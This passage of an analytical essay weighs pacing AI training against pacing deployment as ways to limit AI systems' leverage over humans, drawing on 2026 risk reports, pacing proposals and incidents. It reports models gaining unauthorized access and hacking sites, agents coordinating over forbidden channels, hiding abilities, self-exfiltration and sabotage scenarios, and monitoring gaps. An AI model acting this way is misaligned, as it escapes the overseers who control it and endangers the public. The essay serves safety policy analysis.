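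The example also treats humanity as one party that can see what is coming and act. But thousands of companies each decide how much work to hand over, and each gets the benefit while adding very little to everyone's total dependence. There might be no one who can take the preventive action that the model predicts. In that case, the more likely danger is that people drift into the bottom row of the table, and pacing deployment would help mainly by giving them time to keep substitutes ready.

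Mohseni's model gives some independent support for the idea that factors other than capability matter. In his two-period version, if humans would halt the transition at given levels of AI independence, AI bargaining power and human losses from conflict, they would also halt it at any higher levels. Deployment could raise all three. But Mohseni assumes that they rise with capability, so his model doesn't show how much they would rise if capability didn't.

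Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which capabilities stop improving but today's models continue to spread. Anthropic would still expect major changes. Its early example is Project Glasswing, in which the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The hard part of cyber defense then shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, and as a company that sells AI, it has an interest in predicting large effects from it. But the example shows that deploying a model can change the balance between attackers and defenders even if the model itself doesn't improve.

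### When a capable model gets its own access

Capability and deployment are harder to separate in practice than in the example. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered how likely AI models are to sabotage organizations that use them heavily. It would consider serious harm very unlikely if the models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider such harm highly plausible if organizations routinely let models do major technical work with very little oversight, as they might a senior employee.

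This comparison changes both the models' skill and the amount of oversight, so we can't use it to judge which matters more. Anthropic also expects that organizations would give this kind of freedom to models about as capable as its own research scientists. If so, making models more capable also leads to their deployment. A developer could then pace deployment only by continuing to refuse its customers and itself access that becomes more valuable with every new model.

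A sufficiently capable model may gain access to systems without anyone's permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, after a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. A model that couldn't hack would have done little with the same connection. A more capable model can gain more access from a single human mistake, so the developer's deployment decisions explain less of the model's power as capability rises.

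At the extreme, a system that could break into other people's computers and stay there would have about the same power no matter what its developer allowed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached that point.

Redwood Research expects the full automation of AI research to help a misaligned system for two reasons. One concerns capability, because the skills needed for the research overlap with those needed to plan a takeover. The other concerns deployment, because handing over the research gives AI systems more power and leaves people with less oversight. A developer could address the loss of oversight by not giving the research to a model capable of it, but the model would keep its skill at planning.

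### What developers can control, measure and undo

The claim that deployment is easier to manage holds for some parts of deployment and fails for others:

| What grows | Can the developer limit it? | Can people measure it? | Can the developer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Yes, though rivals may continue | With increasing difficulty | It can delete the model but still knows how to train another |
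| Number of copies | Yes, through its chips | Yes, from its own records | Yes, within minutes on its own machines |
| Access to tools and accounts | Yes, unless the model finds its own | Mostly | It can withdraw access, but not what the model has already done |
| Customers' dependence | Only indirectly | Rarely, unless customers run drills | No, because customers must rebuild their own alternatives |

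The strongest argument for pacing deployment rather than training is that capability is hard to measure. A developer that wants to hold capability to a certain pace must know how capable its models are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and METR could not set an upper limit on that time without designing new tasks.

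Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone, because a model might hide its abilities to avoid being stopped. A cap on copies or permissions is harder to evade this way, because the developer can count both without the model's cooperation.

But counting copies is much easier than knowing what they are doing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would catch serious misbehavior. He points out that the company had run about 141,000 test sessions with possible internet access, including three in which models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI, and monitoring that works in principle is not much help if nobody has looked at the records.

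Developers have less control over deployment than the argument assumes. The company that runs a large training run controls the machines and can stop it with a single decision, whereas deployment also depends on what each customer does. A developer can limit sales, but it cannot make a hospital keep the staff who know how to work without the model.

A deployment gets harder to reverse over time. On the day of release, the developer can withdraw a model with almost no harm. Two years later, it can still switch the model off in minutes, but customers may need months to replace it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. A trained model that no one uses is the easiest to give up, because deleting it interrupts nobody's work.

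Deployment is therefore easier to reverse than training mainly in that people can stop copies and cancel permissions. Dependence may be harder to reverse than anything else in the table. A developer that plans to release a model widely now and slow down later if trouble appears has the order wrong, because it has the best options before customers reorganize around the model.

### Models that stay inside the company

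Release limits also don't cover a developer's internal use of its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, across its research, model training and security, sometimes without a human operator. Anthropic had started using the model internally before releasing it, as it had with its other leading models.

In August, Anthropic described Model 2, a model it did not plan to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. The company considered it a noticeable improvement for internal work on Mythos 5, its best released model. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Measuring the pace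 of deployment by public releases would miss this internal use.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes it led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suspects that Anthropic specialized Model 2 for internal tasks. If so, a general test could seriously understate how much such a model helps the company that has it.

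The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also compares internal and external use. For the kinds of misalignment it considered most relevant, the company judged catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use. That judgment makes sense, even for a company whose models have so many outside users, if what matters is access to the weights, the training data and the next model, since customers can't give a model any of those.

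A developer can also come to depend on its own model, which gives it a strong reason to keep using a model it has begun to distrust. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and one employee had gone about five months without writing any. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower, but if the estimate is right, losing AI would cut their output by three quarters.

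Using a model internally also speeds up training, so it is hard to say whether a developer is pacing deployment or training. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

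If, as these estimates suggest, progress runs at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI's help would be roughly 1.2 times the old one. Barring models from AI research would therefore cut the speed of progress by about 40%, even if the company kept every chip it uses for training. The true figure could be much smaller. When METR included models from all developers, the index showed progress at only 1.4 times the earlier rate, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

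Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders mostly can't see what METR based its conclusions on. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how fast power is shifting inside a leading developer, and they would need to know that to trust a promise to go slowly.

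Even people with access disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the warning threshold in its policy, a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. In August the company said it had not, though with less confidence than before. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. A rule that slows training when the pace of progress doubles may therefore take effect months late, after the models have already been doing the research it was meant to slow.

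### Trained models as stored power

A model that its developer has trained but not released resembles a stock of enriched uranium. Arms control experts use "breakout time" to mean the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Iran had no bomb, but other countries responded to how quickly it could get one, and negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

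An unreleased model can have a very short breakout time because the developer can use its training chips to run copies. If people expect the developer to run those copies as soon as it changes its mind, pausing deployment does little to reassure them.

Delaying release can also make the eventual jump larger. If progress is twice as fast as before, a developer that keeps training but delays release for six months accumulates what used to be a year of improvement. Suppose each new generation would raise the AI's chance of prevailing by 0.06 once it was in full use. In the two-period example, humans tolerate a rise of up to 0.1, so the deal would survive the release of one generation but not of two together, which would raise the chance by 0.12.

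The obvious reply is that a stored model matters in a dispute between humans and AI only if the AI can use it. A government that enriches uranium also decides whether to build a bomb, whereas people, not the AI, hold an unreleased model and decide whether to use it.

The stored model may strengthen people's position. A developer with an unreleased model in reserve can replace the one it has deployed, so it loses less by shutting that one down. This works only if the reserve model will do the work. Redwood Research suggests changing major parts of training, such as the data, between runs, so that successive misaligned models are less likely to share goals. A reserve model trained this way would be a better substitute.

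But the reply is much weaker for a model like Model 2, which was running every day inside the company. Anthropic's list of dangers to guard against includes a model copying its own weights to outside machines and a model running inside the company without authorization. Either would let the AI use power that its developer had meant to hold back. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm by these routes will probably be prevented. Mowshowitz, an outsider who cannot see all of Anthropic's security, is not convinced that it can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. His doubt seems fair, because the case for safety rests partly on models' limited ability to act covertly, and that may change.

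A second difficulty is that even if the AI cannot release itself, people may expect the developer to release it early, and the commitment problem depends on what people expect. A company might sincerely plan to hold a model for a year, then release it after three months because a rival has launched something similar. For the public, power then shifts just as fast as if the AI had released itself. So a stored model is safe only as long as people control it and can also believe one another's promises to keep it stored.

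Slower training avoids this because there is less to store. It also affects what an early misaligned system might do, since such a system may prefer a risky move now to certain replacement later. Keeping its successor in storage does not remove that pressure if the early system knows the developer could deploy the successor tomorrow.

### The case for gradual release

If stored power makes later jumps more dangerous, developers have a reason to release models early and in small steps. Each step moves the balance of power only a little, and people can respond before the next one. Software companies can fix the flaws that one model finds before a better model finds more. People can also learn how a model behaves when thousands of strangers use it, which is hard to reproduce in tests. Anthropic conceded in February that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how its own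 staff did.

Gradual release may also reduce the other main cause of conflict, private information. People who have worked with a model for a year know more about what it can do than people who have only read its test scores, so both sides are less likely to misjudge how a dispute would end. A misaligned model could still hide its aims, and any abilities it didn't need to show, during that year.

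But every release adds to people's dependence on AI. Suppose again that a new generation raises the AI's chance of prevailing by 0.06, but customers also hand over enough work to raise the human cost of conflict by 0.05. The total rise of 0.11 is more than humans will tolerate, so the deal breaks even if releases come one at a time. If people kept their alternatives ready and the cost rose by only 0.02, the total would be 0.08 and the deal would hold.

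Gradual release therefore works best when use of a model grows faster than people's dependence on it. A company can give a model a large share of its work while paying its staff to keep practicing the same tasks. A developer can also expand a model's permissions on a separate schedule from its sales. It might let a million people ask the model questions for a year before letting it move money or start more copies of itself. The developer would learn a lot from the questions, and the model would gain very little leverage in a dispute.

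Even then, small releases only guard against sudden shifts in power. To keep a good bargaining position, people also need to limit how dependent they become on AI systems, even if that dependence grows gradually.

### Which kind of pacing suits which system

The answer depends on where a system's power comes from and who controls that source:

| System or stage | Pacing that does more | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
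| A modest model with many users, such as one that runs payroll | Deployment | Most of its leverage comes from people's reliance on it |
| A strong model that people can still contain | Deployment, including use inside the developer | People control its copies and permissions |
| A model that does much of the developer's AI research | Internal deployment, which also slows training | The same work adds to its power and speeds up its successors |
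| A model that could get and keep its own access | Training | Limits on deployment would no longer hold it |
| A model that people already cannot do without | Neither at first | People need working substitutes before they can slow or stop it |

For most systems in use in 2026, pacing deployment probably limits bargaining power more than pacing training does, provided that it covers developers' internal use. These systems' power still depends heavily on chips and permissions that people can take away. If a developer stopped training but let its current models into every power company and payment system, the models' bargaining position would still improve for years.

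Pacing training becomes more important relative to pacing deployment as models get closer to being able to do AI research by themselves or keep themselves running outside the developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no clear bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from accelerating. Extrapolating this trend is risky, and a shortage of chips or good research ideas could still slow it. But if he is right, limits on deployment may be enough for only another year or so.

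Developers are also unlikely to know exactly when limits on deployment will stop working. The tests for this are becoming less informative, and a model that could escape its limits would have reason to hide it. If a developer waits for proof that a model can get its own access, that proof may be an actual escape. To avoid this, the developer would have to slow training while the limits still appear to work, and accept that it might be slowing down too soon.

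## What current pacing proposals would do to AI power

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," meaning development that AI systems largely carry out themselves. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the tools ready for later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter also did not specify whether companies should pace training, use or both.

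*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, defines pacing more exactly as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI systems above some level of capability. A country could pace AI in this sense while its companies ran ten times as many copies of their existing models and connected them to every bank. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a post for the research group Forethought, includes continued use in its definition, under which companies would run their research below its maximum speed "while continuing to deploy AI."

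### Rules about how companies use their chips

Lifland and colleagues published four proposals a week after the letter. The simplest would pause capability improvements until better rules are ready. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for research.

A less drastic rule would reserve at least 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so they would check only that the company published the code and results from the 25%, with few exceptions. A company would gain little from using that share to improve its models, because rivals could copy the published work. The government would also measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was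 still too fast.

The group's alternative to these minimum shares is to limit which models a company may use for AI research. A company might have to wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it this way. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its goals. In Redwood Research's scenario, the first model sabotaged the research and its successor took over.

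The last proposal would cap risk itself, for example at less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors. The assessors could consider copies, permissions and dependence, so this is the only one of the four proposals that could cover every source of AI power. It is also the hardest to carry out, because assessors would have to make subjective estimates that a government could distort.

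In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the idea of minimum shares into a fuller plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the model and the chip-hours. AI tools and human reviewers would then classify the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Once outsiders could trust these figures, companies would move computing power away from capabilities research.

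In the plan's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Programs that screen for misuse and research with little effect on capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen's longer version also counts customer conversations that the company later trains on toward the capabilities share, which is then 66% before the change and 20% after it.

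Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI systems build better AI systems) by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

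### Where the computing power goes

A rise from 19% to 51% gives customers about 2.7 times as much computing power. For a company with as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the earlier estimates imply an increase from about 7 million typical coding agents to about 19 million, if the model is the size of Kimi K2.6. A 70% minimum would multiply the customers' share by 3.7. A pause that sent every working chip to customers would multiply it by about five, so the strictest of these limits on capability would expand deployment fastest.

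Larsen and Dean judge their plan mainly by how long it would delay dangerous capabilities. In their outline, they treat serving customers as a safe use for the freed chips and do not consider the extra copies of AI systems, or the reliance on them, that could follow.

The total number of copies would grow much less than 2.7-fold, because research runs copies too. Suppose half the computing power for capabilities research runs copies. Before the change, copies would use 51% of the company's computing power, with 19% for customers and 32% for research. Afterward they would use 60.5%, with 51% for customers and 9.5% for research, an increase of about a fifth in the total.

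The bigger change is in where the copies work. Moving them out of research probably lowers the AI side's chance of winning a conflict, because customers can't give a copy access to the weights or the next model. But the same computing power then does work outside the company that people may come to need, so they would have more to lose in a conflict.

The two-period example shows how these effects can cancel. Suppose the AI's chance of prevailing is 0.1. Without pacing, better models would add 0.08 to that chance, and reliance would add 0.03 to the human cost of conflict. The total, 0.11, is just above 0.1, the largest total at which a deal can hold. If reallocation cut the increase from better models to 0.03 but made reliance grow 2.7 times as much, reliance would add 0.08 to the human cost, and the total would still be 0.11.

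If ten later prizes are at stake instead of one, a rise in the AI's chance counts ten times as much. The totals are then 0.83 without pacing and 0.38 with it. Reallocation helps a lot here, although the deal still fails. These numbers are invented, and reliance need not grow in proportion to computing power, because customers might use the extra chips for faster answers or for entertainment they could easily give up.

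The effect also depends on how much computing power a company already gives customers. If that share is about half, as OpenAI's was in 2025, even the 70% minimum would raise it to only 1.4 times its current level. Growth would also bring the extra copies anyway. Capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6 times a year, and at that rate it would grow 2.7 times in about eight months.

If growth continued at that pace, a model delayed by a year could start with 4.6 times as many copies as it would have had on time. People would have that year to prepare for it, but they might also spend it handing work to earlier models.

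### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower capability growth. Two developments had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

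That fear depends as much on the number of agents and their access as on their skill. The July agents gained much of their power by dividing up work over a channel they were not supposed to have. Yet Amodei's main remedy is to slow the growth of capabilities. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research. He also proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators can check promises of restraint, and he committed Anthropic to doing so.

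*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

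A waiting period on internal deployment slows capability growth but doesn't stop the company from selling the new model to customers on the first day. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) distinguishes delays that apply only inside a company from "uniform" delays that also apply outside it. The post considers compute caps about as good as these delays, or slightly better. It favors combining them because a cap slows progress immediately, while a delay slows it more in the long run.

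Researchers have tried to estimate how much time each measure would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of computing power | About a year | An intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
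| Waiting period of 60 days | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

The two superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The other waiting-period figures and the pretraining estimate come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the pretraining estimate is a little too low. For his waiting-period figures, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

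Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation. If the model is roughly right, a 60-day wait would fall well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

A delay of a few months could still matter for bargaining if it let people replace a system or practice working without it. But a voluntary wait reassures people only if they expect the company to keep to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even enforcing a waiting period requires outsiders to see how a company uses its chips. Otherwise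 the company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

The proposal in Amodei's second essay would also let the government block a commercial release or internal deployment that presents an unacceptable risk. This could directly limit copies and access, one model at a time. It would do less to limit dependence, which can grow through thousands of uses that each look harmless.

### Limits based on prediction error

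Companies could also pace themselves by how well their models predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

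Loss measures a model's errors before reinforcement learning. If q is the probability that the model gave the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln q over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often report this as a perplexity of 8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

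Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the training stage where it learns to write code and solve science problems. A company might therefore stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at the tasks that worry people.

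A limit on the size of training runs would have problems too. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a rule that covered only larger runs would have missed them.

Pachocki's proposal has the same weakness as Goldstein's cap on capability growth, because prediction error is a poor measure of power. A company's loss curve would look the same whether the company ran a thousand copies of its model or a hundred million, and whether or not those copies controlled a power grid.

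### Holding models back

Governments and companies also restricted deployment several times in 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had to postpone its general release and divide access into tiers with different restrictions.

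By November, restricted access had become part of how Anthropic sold its strongest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organizations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

This kind of restriction limits access to the model without changing its weights. It limits what most copies will do but does not necessarily reduce how many run. The organizations with full access may also be the ones a shutdown would hurt most, because they use the model to protect other people's systems. The weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were a rare chance to learn how well customers manage without a leading model, and a record of what they switched to would be useful evidence of how much they depended on those models.

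OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. About seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers had only a short wait. The decision may have had a larger effect on the bargaining position of the shelved model, which was possibly misaligned, because it never gained customers who relied on it.

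OpenAI also paused training twice. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now runs its leading training jobs without live internet access. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

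These pauses probably delayed capabilities very little. Lifland estimates that even a much longer pretraining delay would set capabilities back only two or three days, because other research continues. The new containment may do more to limit AI power, since agents that lose their connection and can be stopped in 35 seconds are less likely to prevail. But it works only while the copies are on machines OpenAI controls, and it does nothing about customers' reliance, which kept growing during both pauses.

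| Measure | Capability growth | Copies | Access | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | Nearly stops | About 5 times as many for customers | Ends most use in research | Likely rises fastest |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Slows a lot | Up to 3.7 times as many for customers | Leaves little use in capabilities research | Likely rises |
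| Verified reallocation | Slows by about a year with a 15% cap | About 2.7 times as many for customers in the illustration | Moves copies out of capabilities research | Likely rises |
| Older models only, or a waiting period, for AI research | Slows by months | Little change | Keeps the newest model out of research | Little change among customers |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Slows pretraining | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
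| Restricted tiers | Little effect | Fewer with full abilities | Narrower for most users | Lower for the public, perhaps high for approved users |
| Shelved release | Little effect | None for customers | Internal use may continue | Prevents reliance on that model |
| Short training pause | Days at most | Fewer in training | Interrupts the affected jobs | No direct effect |

The measures in the first three rows weaken AI systems mainly by taking them out of research, and do little to keep customers from relying on AI. Restricted tiers and shelved releases do more to limit that reliance but allow the research to continue. None of the eight measures directly limits both AI's role in research and customers' reliance on it.

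### Whether customers should get more

Shifting chips from research to serving customers makes a slowdown cheaper for AI companies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might make this shift. The investor David Sacks has also favored using computing power for products. A company that earns money from the freed chips has less reason to evade the rule or lobby against it, but it still has some, and Leicht warns that limits on inputs such as computing power look fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

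Leicht would combine input limits with safety gates, which require a company to meet a standard before it goes further, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He expects frightened politicians to choose blunt rules if nobody has prepared better ones, such as an order to put all computing power into serving customers. That order would be easy to write and would look cautious, but it would increase deployment more than any other measure in the table.

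More customer use can also make people safer. Leicht thinks slower progress at the frontier gives cyber defenders time to catch up while use of existing models continues to spread. IFP, a US think tank, wants companies to move resources from the riskiest automated research to either wider use or work on safety and resilience. It also wants any new rule to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A company that kept its best models to itself could gain great power over everyone else, and wider access reduces that advantage.

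People also learn about a model by using it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition, partly because outside access "spreads power and information about model capabilities."

The power in that quotation is power for people who use AI. Whether wider access gives people more power relative to AI systems depends on whether the copies do what their users want. The same question affects Parrack's argument that the United States can afford to slow down. He estimates that it has nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China spent half of its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, the rest would be

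(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

times as large on the American side. The United States could use it to run AI workers throughout the economy and, if necessary, the military. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every attacker that China could field.

This is a fairly convincing argument about the two countries, provided that export controls hold. But a country that relied on such a workforce to stay ahead of China would find it very hard to shut the AIs down, because it would lose its military advantage as well as their work. If the AI workers shared a misaligned disposition, the 17-to-1 advantage would measure how much the country had at risk. Parrack has little reason to consider this, because he takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks only how far pacing would set the country back in its rivalry with China.

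Reallocation would also shrink the reserve of research chips that a company could use to serve a rival's customers if the rival's model had to be shut down. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 19% of its computing power serving customers and 64% in capabilities research. Switching the research chips to serving customers would let it serve (19 + 64) / 19 = 4.4 times as many people as before. After reallocation, with 51% serving customers and 19% in research, the same switch would let it serve only (51 + 19) / 51 = 1.4 times as many.

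Suppose three companies of equal size divide the market, and one has to withdraw its model. The other two must each serve 1.5 times as many customers. They could do so easily before reallocation, but afterward they would be slightly short of chips even if they stopped all capabilities research, and would have to take some from safety work too. A plan could avoid this by requiring companies to keep some capacity free for one another's customers, though they would be paying for chips that earn nothing.

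On balance, moving chips from capabilities research to customers probably reduces AI power in the near term. Fewer copies would work on capabilities research, where they could do most to help a misaligned system prevail, and stronger systems would arrive later. But humans would be in a weaker position later if customers became dependent and the spare capacity was gone. The plan is therefore much better if the government also protects substitutes, which would mean using some of the chips, and some of the year gained, to prepare for doing without a model.

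### What a plan for both would need to measure

Current proposals already cover much of the information. A 2025 United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI lists the amount and allocation of computing power among what outsiders can check now or in the near future. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. IFP would add the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. None of these measurements shows how badly customers would fare without a model.

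A plan that paced both capability and deployment would need at least these:

| Quantity | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Tests on private tasks, along with pretraining loss | Models may hide abilities, and loss leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Copies | Tokens written per second, by model and purpose | Averages hide how many copies could run in an emergency |
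| Access | Share of copies that can reach the internet, use credentials, spend money or start more copies | Customers supply many of the tools themselves |
| Latent power | Unreleased models, and the copies that research chips could run | Companies regard this as secret |
| Dependence | Daily loss and recovery time in drills, by sector and by model | Customers have to switch off something that works |

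Companies could count copies from the logs that Larsen and Dean want them to keep. If a model wrote 86.4 billion tokens for customers in a day, it would average a million per second, the output of about 29,000 copies writing 35 tokens per second each. The same logs could record each copy's permissions, at least for tools that the company provides.

Secrecy is easier to handle for some of these figures than for others. When METR examined Anthropic, it kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence the company had redacted. Under a similar arrangement, auditors could confirm that a company's stored models stayed within a limit without publishing what those models can do.

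Information about dependence has to come from another source, because the developer doesn't know how its customers would cope without its model. A regulator could start with the largest users in power, finance and health care, and collect the results of their drills. It would need separate figures for losing one model and for losing several at once. It could then use chip logs to check whether the remaining suppliers had enough capacity to take over.

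The plan could then tie growth in use to customers' readiness to switch to a substitute. Suppose reallocation gave a company's customers 2.7 times as much AI work and raised their daily loss in a stoppage by the same factor. A customer that used to need four days to switch would have to do it in about a day and a half to lose no more than before. If drills showed that switching still took four days, the regulator could hold back new permissions in that sector until the time came down.
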